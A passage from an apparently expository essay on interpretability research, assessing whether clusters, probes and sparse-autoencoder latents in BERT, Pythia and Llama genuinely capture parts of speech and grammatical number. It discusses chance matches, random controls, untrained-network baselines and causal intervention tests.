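| 10 | 0.014% | 4.6% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.36% |

The last column shows why a control matters more for merged tags than for fine ones. If a single noun tag covered 60% of types, more than a third of random pairs would share that tag.

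A cluster can also match any tag in the set, which raises the odds of a chance match. With five tags that cover 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15% of types, two random types share a tag with probability 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.215. Suppose 200 of a layer's 1,000 clusters had only two types each. About 43 of them would then match by chance, or 4.3% of all clusters, which is about a third of the 13% that Sajjad and colleagues report for parts of speech in cased BERT. The figure of 200 is hypothetical, and Sajjad and colleagues don't report how many of their clusters are this small.

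Most of their clusters are probably much larger. With 250,000 tokens and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 250 tokens. No word type has more than ten tokens, so a cluster of that size contains at least 25 different words, and 23 of 25 words would almost never share a tag that covers 30% of types by chance. Chance is therefore a serious explanation only for small clusters, and setting a minimum cluster size removes most chance matches. Hawasly et al. and Durrani et al. both ignored clusters with five word types or fewer. A random cluster of six types would match a 30% tag less than 0.1% of the time, but a 60% tag nearly 5% of the time.

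### Ten tokens of one word

These calculations count word types. Counting tokens would make a chance match seem far less likely than it is. Suppose a cluster contains all ten tokens of "good" and all ten of "great", each tagged as an adjective, and that the tag has a frequency of 30%. If the 20 tokens were independent, the probability that all of them would have this tag by chance would be 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. But if one token of "good" is an adjective, the other nine almost certainly are too. The cluster therefore amounts to two independent draws, and the probability is about 9% (0.3²).

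Statisticians correct for repeated observations with an effective sample size. If each word contributes *m* tokens, and *r* is the correlation between the tags of two tokens of the same word, then *n* tokens are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r).

With 20 tokens, ten per word, and r = 1, the result is 2. If some tokens of a word take another tag and r drops to 0.8, the result is still only 2.4.

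A label can cover far more tokens than types. In the extended dataset that Dalvi and colleagues built from BERT's clusters, the label for tokens with dots covers 22,547 tokens but only 31 types. The label for people's names at the start of a sentence covers 3,481 tokens and 1,772 types. The names are much better evidence of a general category, although there are far fewer tokens.

### The usual tag of each word

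Many words have a single usual tag. According to Li and colleagues' figures, about three-quarters of the dictionary words that are mainly nouns hardly ever serve as verbs. A method that only grouped tokens of the same word would therefore produce groups with very uniform tags. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the same danger for probes. For example, a classifier could learn to pair the word "walk" with the tag "verb" without ever using the word's role in the sentence.

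Word identity could explain a match in two ways. The weak explanation is that the network only detects that two tokens are the same word. This fully explains a cluster that contains one word, but not a cluster of 25 different nouns. The strong explanation is that the network stores a typical class for each word and uses it regardless of the sentence. This could explain the larger cluster, because its words would lie close together if they are usually nouns. The stored classes are real grammatical information, but a network can use them without context, and a simple table of word vectors could contain them too.

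Static embeddings, which are tables with one fixed vector per word, would test the strong form. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from the words that tend to occur near each word. If clusters of static embeddings also matched 13% of the time, BERT's layers would have added nothing that the match rate can detect. A closer comparison would replace each token's vector with the average vector of its word in the same layer. This would remove only the effect of the sentence, so the difference in match rate would show how much context contributes. The 2022 papers report neither comparison, though their results for BERT's embedding layer serve as a rough substitute. Bondielli and colleagues made such a comparison for latents and found that stored word vectors did equally well.

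To test whether matches arise by chance, researchers can draw random groups of words with the same sizes as the real clusters, or keep the clusters and shuffle the labels. If they shuffle the tags among all tokens, ten tokens of "good" end up with ten unrelated tags. Almost no cluster then matches a category, so the real match rate looks misleadingly high by comparison. Shuffling the tags among word types instead gives all ten tokens the same tag, so a cluster with only two types keeps its real chance of matching. Random groups must also keep tokens of the same type together for this reason.

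### Control tasks for probes

The literature on probes faced this problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the test with a random tag for each word type that Bondielli and colleagues later used on latents. They drew the tags in the same proportions as in real text, so that common tags stayed common. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and on random tags its selectivity:

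selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

They tested it on ELMo with the Penn tags. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a single table of weights, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine the vector's numbers in more complicated ways. Two of the random-tag figures below are calculated from the other two columns by subtraction.

| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
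|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | ELMo's word vectors, untrained upper layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer memorised nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, is the most popular way to limit memorisation in such probes, but it did not reliably help. Making the hidden layer much smaller raised selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

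For the last row of the table, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers that read the sentence with untrained ones. The probe still tagged 96.3% of tokens correctly, only 0.3 points below its accuracy on ELMo's second layer. But random tags are much harder to predict from the second layer than from the untrained ones, so word identity is less accessible there. Since the probe still does well on real tags, Hewitt and Liang conclude that it must rely on something else the second layer has learned. On their reading, the small difference in accuracy does not mean that the layer learned nothing about parts of speech from context.

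Selectivity is an imperfect measure of a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains the tags by prompting the language model itself. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags and about 94% on real ones, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags measures the probe alone. Any probe can memorise tags more easily when each vector clearly identifies its word, so low selectivity may come from the vectors as much as from the probe.

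### The same idea for clusters

The objection from word identity applies to clusters as well as to probes, because the vectors identify words and the algorithm can group them on that basis. Dalvi and colleagues present clustering as an answer to worries about powerful probes, and they are right that clustering cannot memorise tags, because the algorithm never receives any.

A control task for clusters needs no training. Researchers can give each word type a random tag, in realistic proportions, and subtract the share of clusters that pass the 90% rule with these tags from the share that pass with the real ones. A cluster containing only one word type passes with either real or random tags, so it adds nothing to the difference. A cluster of 25 different nouns counts in full because it passes with the real tags but almost never with random ones.

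This leaves open whether the network responds to the sentence or only to each word's usual tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning models, suggests a way to separate the two. It uses probes to predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. The paper uses two controls. One gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so position alone did not explain their scores. The average margin was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is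 guessing and 1 is perfect.

For clusters, the controls use word type instead of position. The first assigns each word a random tag, as in Hewitt and Liang. The second shuffles the real tags among the tokens of the same word. Suppose "drink" and "cook" each occur five times as a verb and five times as a noun, and "eat" occurs ten times as a verb. A cluster with all the tokens of "eat" and only the verb tokens of the other two has 20 members, all verbs. After the shuffle, only about half of its "drink" and "cook" tokens would still be tagged as verbs. Purity would fall to about 75%, and the cluster would no longer match the verb category.

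This shuffle does not affect words with only one tag. If the match rate hardly changed, the usual tags of words would be enough to explain the matches. A large drop would show that the network separates different uses of the same word. The test needs only the existing clusters and tags, so it would take very little work to run on the 2022 data.

| Control for clusters | What it keeps | What a higher real match rate rules out |
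|---|---|---|
| Random tag for each word type | cluster sizes and repeated words | luck and repetition |
| Real tags shuffled within each word | each word's usual tags | usual tags as the full explanation |
| Average vector for each word | what the layer stores about each word in general | word vectors without context as the full explanation |

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control replaces the trained network with an untrained one. If the results are similar, the method must be picking up something other than what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random versions of those models. The first had all its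 weights replaced with random numbers, the second kept the trained word vectors but had all other weights replaced, and the third was the model as it stood before training.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE, based on example texts. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a text fitted the description. Heap and colleagues scored each description by how well these judgements separated correct marks from incorrect ones.

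The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, while the random networks did relatively worse in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's word vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that two tokens of "dog" had nothing in common. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing. This suggests that the descriptions of the random networks succeed because each word has a consistent vector, which random layers pass on in altered form.

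The latents themselves fit this explanation. In the random networks, most respond to one token or a handful. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. (The base of the logarithm only changes the unit.) In the trained networks, entropy rises from layer to layer, while in the random ones it stays low.

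The descriptions can make such latents sound more general than they are. One latent in a random network has top examples that all feature the word "tasks", and the Llama model described it as "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs". Another responds to "small", and its description begins with "Adjectives describing size". Both would also score high on purity, since "tasks" is nearly always a plural noun and "small" is nearly always an adjective. High purity in a trained network's latents therefore means little unless it is compared with the purity of latents in a random network.

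The trained network has latents that fire on many different tokens and still fit their descriptions, and the random networks lack such latents, so Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real. A simple way to focus on these latents would be to count only those that respond to at least, say, ten word types, much like setting a minimum cluster size.

Neither 2022 paper reports clusters from an untrained network. If all the weights were random, "good" would be no closer to "great" than to "Tuesday", so large clusters of adjectives should disappear. Some matches would probably remain among words that share a piece such as "-ing", so testing an untrained network would show how much spelling contributes. Randomising only the layers above the trained word vectors would show what the words' usual classes add, as it did for ELMo.

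A newer study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), left the network unchanged but fixed parts of the SAE at random values and trained the rest on vectors from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual latents correspond to known concepts, including syntactic ones.

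These SAEs were only partly random. In one version, the latents' directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. In the others, either the directions or the encoder stayed random while the other part was trained. The result suggests that many different sets of latents can reflect grammatical structure about equally well, so a match between one latent and "determiner" may be weak evidence that the latent is a natural unit of the network. The result doesn't show that the network lacks grammatical structure, because the vectors came from a trained network. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B have as many latents as the one that Bondielli and colleagues used, so a partly random SAE of this size would be a good control for the part-of-speech groups.

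Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial vectors they built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. These SAEs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors. If real networks behave similarly, a rare category may have no latent even though the network represents it.

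### A tagger built on BERT

Random tagging errors lower the match rate, but errors that follow BERT's own grouping can raise it. Such errors are possible in both 2022 papers because their taggers are built on BERT.

In phrases such as "rental equipment", "rental" could be a noun or an adjective, and probes in the study by Hewitt and Liang often confused the two. Suppose BERT places 15 such nouns in a cluster with 85 adjectives. With correct tags, the cluster is 85% adjectives and falls short of the threshold for that label. If the tagger mistakes six of the nouns for adjectives because their BERT vectors resemble those of the adjectives, the cluster reaches 91% and passes. It then gets the label partly because the tags and the clusters both depend on BERT's vectors.

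The tagger's accuracy of 96.7% only loosely limits this effect. At that rate, about 8,250 of the 250,000 clustered tokens would have a wrong tag. Raising a cluster of 250 tokens from 80% to 90% takes 25 wrong tags, so in theory the errors could push 330 clusters over the threshold. The true number must be far smaller, because reaching 330 would require every error to fall in exactly the right place. But the accuracy figure includes easy words like "the", so the error rate for the content words in the clusters may be higher than 3.3%.

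The comparison between models is some evidence against a strong bias in the tagger towards BERT's clusters. Such a bias should make BERT match more often than other models, but cased BERT has the lowest part-of-speech match rate of the seven models, at 13%, compared with 18% for RoBERTa and 17% for XLNet. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the models differ in other ways and may confuse the same words. The WordNet and LIWC results don't depend on the tagger, since those labels come from word lists.

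Clustering text that people tagged by hand would avoid the problem. The Penn training set has 36,557 sentences, or some 730,000 tokens if the sentences are about as long as those in the news sample. That is almost three times as many tokens as Sajjad and colleagues clustered. The limits on word frequency would remove many of them, but enough might remain to check the rate for at least one model. Another option is an older tagger that doesn't use a neural network. It would make more errors, but they would be less likely to correlate with BERT's vectors.

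### One kind of text

Both teams drew their sentences from the same collection of 2018 news articles. Dalvi and colleagues also removed closed-class words, so their 30% applies only to content words. This filter barely changes the odds of a chance match, because English has few closed-class word types. Their limit of ten occurrences may matter more. A word that appears only a few times has little opportunity to appear with two different tags, so word identity can explain more of the matches in this sample.

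A label can also be right for one kind of text and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT's last layer. They represented each sentence as one vector and searched four collections of text. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people handling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have described the neuron confidently but wrongly.

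The pattern was general. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top sentences and which were random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, produced patterns just as often as a single neuron did. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

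Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end of the same direction differ between collections.

They also checked whether individual words become steadily more common or less common as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4% of pairs, compared with about 6.1% (0.270 × 0.227) expected if the two collections were unrelated. However, the trend went in the same direction in both collections for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the 3.1% expected by chance. So the neurons have some stable meaning, but much less than any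 single collection suggests.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may not be subject to the illusion. It studies neurons tied to predicting one particular next token, using examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection. Such a narrow role is more likely to stay the same across kinds of text, but the paper concedes that a neuron could still respond most strongly to only one kind.

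Clusters are less prone to the illusion than directions, because clustering is meant only to group neighbouring points, not to describe points further along a direction. But a token's neighbours still depend on the text. "Germany" and "Brazil" may lie close together in news because both are football teams, while a collection of travel writing might separate them by continent. The ranking of the category sets changed when Durrani and colleagues clustered film reviews. To test individual labels, one could assign tokens from novels to the nearest news clusters and measure the purity again. The label should still fit a cluster of past-tense verbs, but it might not fit a cluster that depends on journalists' habits.

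### What the repeated runs can settle

The trends across layers largely held when Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with 600 clusters and with a sample of rarer words, so the trends don't depend on one number of clusters or one vocabulary. Using 600 clusters also slightly reduces the problem of small clusters, because it raises the average from at least 25 word types per cluster to at least 42.

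Neither run tests the other explanations, because both used news text, the same taggers and the same 90% rule, and most words in both samples have a usual tag. An error that affects every run in the same way would not change the trends.

The trends across layers are better evidence against word identity than the repeated runs are. In the higher layers, the tokens of a word spread over more clusters, so a cluster of a given size contains more different words. If chance or word identity explained the part-of-speech matches, they should then become rarer. Instead, they are most common around layers 8 to 10, so something other than word identity must produce the rise. Hewitt and Liang's result for ELMo's second layer supports the same conclusion. The tagger remains a possible source of error, because a BERT tagger normally predicts tags from the top of the network, and its mistakes would most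 resemble the clusters there.

WordNet and LIWC show the opposite trend, which would be expected if the matches came from word identity, because their labels belong to word forms. Many words also have several labels, which gives each cluster more ways to match by chance. A control would be most informative for these word lists. Shuffling the WordNet labels among word types would show how much of the peak in the lower layers comes from words with related meanings.

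## Does a matching label show what the network uses?

Suppose a cluster passes all of these controls. It is large, its words are varied, and people have confirmed by hand that nearly all of them are plural nouns. The network may still not use the fact that they are plural. When a language model continues "The students near the car" with "are" instead of "is", it must use some information about the subject's number, but the cluster doesn't show where that information comes from.

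### Three claims about plural nouns

A label like "plural noun" can support three different claims about a network, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a match supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Number can be read from the activations | a classifier that predicts the number of new words, and does much worse on random tags | good evidence for the words in the cluster |
| The activations are organised by number | vectors that group by number itself, rather than by topic or an "-s" ending | partial evidence |
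| The output depends on number | a different verb when someone changes the number in the vectors | none |

If 95% of a cluster's members are plural nouns, anyone who knows that a token belongs to the cluster can guess that it is plural and be right 95% of the time. That is a form of readability, though the cluster may contain only a few of the plural nouns in the text. It is weaker evidence that the network organises tokens by number, because being plural may be a side effect of what groups them, as capital letters are in a cluster of names. A cluster of "goals", "matches" and "players", for example, could be about sport.

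A network can also use a category without forming clusters for it. In the invented layer with two neurons, for example, tense forms no clusters, but a later layer could still use it.

People have studied the clusters in BERT's last layer most closely, but the architecture alone rules out any effect of these clusters on agreement. Tokens exchange information only inside the layers. After the last layer, BERT predicts each word from the vector at that word's own position, so the final vector of "students" cannot affect the verb. If BERT uses the number of "students" to choose "are", it must get that number from a vector produced by an earlier layer.

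### How an intervention test works

To test the third claim, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its output changes. For agreement, the steps are:

1. Choose a sentence such as "The students near the car" and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".
2. Find a direction, a set of neurons or a set of latents that goes with plural nouns.
3. Remove it from the activations, or replace its value with the one from "The student near the car", and measure the preference again.
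4. Repeat step 3 with a random direction or set of the same size.
5. Check that predictions unrelated to number have stayed the same.

A common measure of a model's preference for the plural verb is m = log P(are) − log P(is). Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 40% and "is" 2%, so m is about 3.0. If removing the plural direction changes these to 10% and 20%, m falls to about −0.7 and the model now prefers the singular. If removing a random direction gives 38% and 2%, m is still about 2.9, so the damage from removing an arbitrary direction can't explain the drop to −0.7.

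For a direction *u* of length 1, removal means subtracting the part of the vector *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

With h = (3, 1) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). To replace the value instead, one adds the difference between the two sentences along *u* and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = h + ((s − h) · u) u,

where *s* is the vector from the other sentence.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses an unusually strict version of steps 4 and 5. It runs each sentence unchanged, then with the chosen latents set to zero, and then with an equal number of random latents set to zero. Zeroing the chosen latents must affect ungrammatical sentences more than zeroing the random ones does, and must leave well-formed sentences nearly unaffected.

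### Removing part of speech from BERT

In an early test of this kind, described in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from BERT's final vectors, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no new classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced vectors.

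In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and got 94% right before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
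| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters here. Removing the coarse tags lowers BERT's score by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by less than five. A probe can find phrase boundaries in the final vectors with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing them doesn't lower the score, so BERT doesn't seem to depend on them at that point.

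Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that probe accuracy does not correlate with how much BERT relies on a property, but six properties are too few to establish this. Their comparison also used the total loss, which did not account for the random control. For grammatical relations, the method removed almost the whole vector, and random removal did nearly as much damage. Ranking the properties by the difference between the last two columns instead raises the correlation from about zero to about 0.6, although that could also be chance. The result for phrase boundaries is much better evidence that a readable property can go unused.

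To check whether they had removed more than intended, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97%, so the missing tags could account for the earlier drop. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 74%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

Removing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT lowered its accuracy at guessing a hidden word from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT put content words where function words belong, for example "rotate" for "and". Dalvi and colleagues had left closed-class words, such as determiners and conjunctions, out of their clusters, so their part-of-speech matches mostly concern the words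 BERT needs this information least to guess.

The layers with the most matches also may not be the ones that matter most. Sajjad and colleagues found that part-of-speech matches peak around layers 8 to 10. With hidden words, removing part-of-speech information does the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. With visible words, which are closer to what the clustering studies used, removing it does the most harm at layer 11.

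### Which latents choose between "is" and "are"?

Part of speech affects nearly every prediction, which makes its effects hard to trace. Agreement is easier to study because it comes down to a choice between two forms of a verb. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced it through Pythia-70M, a small decoder with six layers. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated the indirect effect of each latent:

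effect = m(first sentence, with the latent's value taken from the second) − m(first sentence).

The latents with the largest effects form a circuit. To test it, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

Here "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average value. If the whole model scores 3, the circuit alone scores 2.4, and the model with every unit at its average scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8.

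In circuits of latents, fewer than 100 units were enough to explain most of the model's performance from its third layer upwards. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Removing a few units from the circuit of latents also destroyed agreement, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons.

The comparison slightly favours the latents. The circuits also contain "error" units, which represent the part of a vector that the sparse autoencoder failed to rebuild. A single error unit can carry a lot of information, and removing these units between layers severely disrupted the model.

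For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues inspected a smaller circuit of 86 units by hand. Some latents detect the number of the main subject, others detect the start of the relative clause, and others promote singular or plural verbs. Ideally, labels would give this kind of account, with a role for each unit. But the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance (faithfulness 0.21).

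Later work has weakened the contrast between neurons and latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same kinds of sentence. They took neurons from the middle of each feed-forward block instead of from its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's agreement. The earlier result was therefore due more to which neurons Marks and colleagues chose than to a general property of neurons.

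### Marking a plural without using it

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) ran the most direct test of the plural-noun example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They looked for latents in Pythia-70M whose activations differed clearly between singular and plural nouns. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its value from the other sentence of a pair and measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "is" and "are" or "says" and "say".

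More latents mark plural nouns than affect the verb. A latent can therefore respond only to plural nouns, and so be labelled correctly, without contributing to agreement. It may have another effect, such as helping to choose a later pronoun, or no effect.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found the opposite case, a latent that can affect verb agreement but that, they conclude, the model doesn't use for agreement across relative clauses like the one in "The dogs that the woman sees". Artificially raising the latent at the end of that phrase strongly promotes plural verbs. In unaltered sentences, however, its activation follows the noun inside the relative clause ("woman"), not the subject ("dogs"). To show that a model uses a latent, one must therefore check that it takes suitable values in unaltered sentences, as well as intervene on it.

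Removing the plural latents from a plural subject makes the model produce singular verbs. Adding them to a singular subject makes it produce plural verbs, but this works less well. Latents for singular nouns have less influence than those for plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. They report similar results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

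If they are right, the Penn tags for singular and plural nouns differ in a way that no match rate can show. A cluster of singular nouns can match its tag perfectly even if the network uses only the absence of a plural mark.

### Is the same plural used in other languages?

If a model uses an abstract category like "plural", rather than just a list of English words, the same latent or direction might work in several languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such latents in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained a separate probe for each grammatical property in each of 23 languages, then selected the 32 latents that most influenced each probe.

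For some properties, languages shared up to half of these latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so a few latents account for most of the effect.

This first experiment is an intervention, but it tests only whether probes can read the information. The probes are the researchers' own classifiers, so a drop in their accuracy doesn't show that Llama itself needs the latents.

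Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also altered single latents while the models translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one latent was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and usually left the other properties unchanged. For some properties, one latent was not enough. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translations, so here too, the information a probe can read is not always information the model uses.

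The method needed activations well above their normal range, which sometimes made the model repeat the same token endlessly. Success at such values is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily translates, for the same reason as with the misleading latent in Pythia.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided extreme values by swapping in values from real sentences. For each language, they trained a single direction *u* so that replacing its value with the formula above changed the model's choice of verb. They then used it in other languages. A direction learned from Italian "L'uomo" and "Gli uomini" ("the man" and "the men") should also change "is" to "are" after an English subject.

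Directions transferred between languages in all four models the study tested, which have 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The study covers fifteen languages, as well as pronoun gender and a type of embedded question. The control kept the sentences but replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than the effect on this control, and strongest between languages with similar grammar.

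The transfer to the second language is better evidence than success within one language, because the researchers trained the direction to change that output only in the first language. The transfer also gives some support, at least for grammatical number, to using one set of labels for many languages, as Universal Dependencies does.

### Explaining a single prediction with clusters

So far, the interventions have targeted directions and latents. Yu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model uses a cluster. They wanted to explain individual predictions, for example why a fine-tuned model calls a film review negative. Their method has four steps:

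1. Cluster the vectors of the training texts in each layer.
2. Find the tokens that most influenced the prediction, using a gradient-based score, and keep those that make up half of the total influence.
3. Assign each of these tokens to a cluster with a linear classifier.
4. Show the user the cluster and ask ChatGPT to describe what it has in common with the text.

For instance, a list of important words would show only that the model relied on "trump", while the cluster could show whether the word's vector resembles those of the verb, the family name or the building. But step 3 introduces errors. In BERT's last layer, the classifier picks the right cluster for 84% of tokens in the part-of-speech task but only 68% in the sentiment task.

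Four people judged explanations for 50 predictions. By majority or average verdict, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, while ChatGPT's summary helped in only 17. Helpful explanations can still be wrong about what the model did, so Yu and colleagues also tested them with an intervention. In the last layer, the model reads its verdict from a single vector, which belongs to a marker at the start of the text. They subtracted the mean of the most important cluster from that vector and checked whether the verdict changed. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The results are for RoBERTa:

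| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after subtracting the cluster | Verdicts changed by the cluster | Verdicts changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The cluster's mean has a much larger effect than a random vector, but random vectors are a weak control. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so it would have little effect along the direction that separates positive from negative reviews.

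The cluster's mean probably lies largely along that direction. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters consist almost entirely of reviews from one class. The test may therefore show only that the model uses the difference between positive and negative, which its accuracy already showed. It doesn't show that this cluster matters more than another cluster of negative reviews. Subtracting the mean of another negative cluster instead would test that.

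The changed verdicts may also have a simpler explanation. In the sentiment task, the most important token in the last layer is usually the marker itself, so its cluster consists of markers from similar reviews. Subtracting their mean from one of them may leave very little, and the model might then give nearly the same verdict for every review. If the two classes are equally common, about half of the verdicts would change, close to the 44% and 46% in the table. This explanation would not account for the third task, where a constant answer should change about two-thirds of the verdicts. Reporting which verdicts changed would show whether it is correct.

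The test, like the probes that Mousi and colleagues trained on named clusters, never uses the cluster's description, so it can't show whether ChatGPT described the cluster correctly. Yu and colleagues report that when they told ChatGPT the predicted label, it explained how the cluster supported that label, even when the label was wrong.

### Too much damage, or too little

A large effect can come from removing too much. Plural nouns share other properties, such as the "-s" ending and a tendency to occur without "a". A direction that separates them from singular nouns may include some of these properties. Random removal controls for the amount of damage but not for these related properties.

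Researchers can limit the damage by intervening at fewer points. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reverses the value along one direction for grammatical number, but only where the model gives enough probability to "is", "are", "was" or "were".

Removing a latent can have little effect even when the model uses it, because another latent can take its place. Suppose a model chooses "are" whenever at least one of two plural latents is active. When both are active, removing either one leaves the verb unchanged, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both changes the verb. This is why Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues also remove the whole circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can, there is a backup outside the circuit.

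Later layers can also restore information that researchers remove. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, while leaving the input words visible, the accuracy of probes on the later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so BERT may have rebuilt the tags from information in another form, or from neighbouring words. Phrase boundaries could likewise matter in earlier layers even though they aren't needed in the final vectors.

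Shortcuts in the search can also miss effects. Testing every latent separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. In one set of sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov's gradient search found only one of three plural latents. When they changed the other two by realistic amounts, both strongly affected the verb.

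Nobody has tried an intervention for most of the matches in this literature. Bondielli and colleagues say that their groups of latents predict part of speech but may play no role in how the model processes it. One could test token clusters by taking a plural cluster and a singular cluster with similar words from a middle layer, and shifting the vector of "students" towards the singular by the difference between their means. If the verb changed from "are" to "is", and shifts of the same length between other pairs of clusters had no such effect, the label "plural noun" would describe something the model uses.
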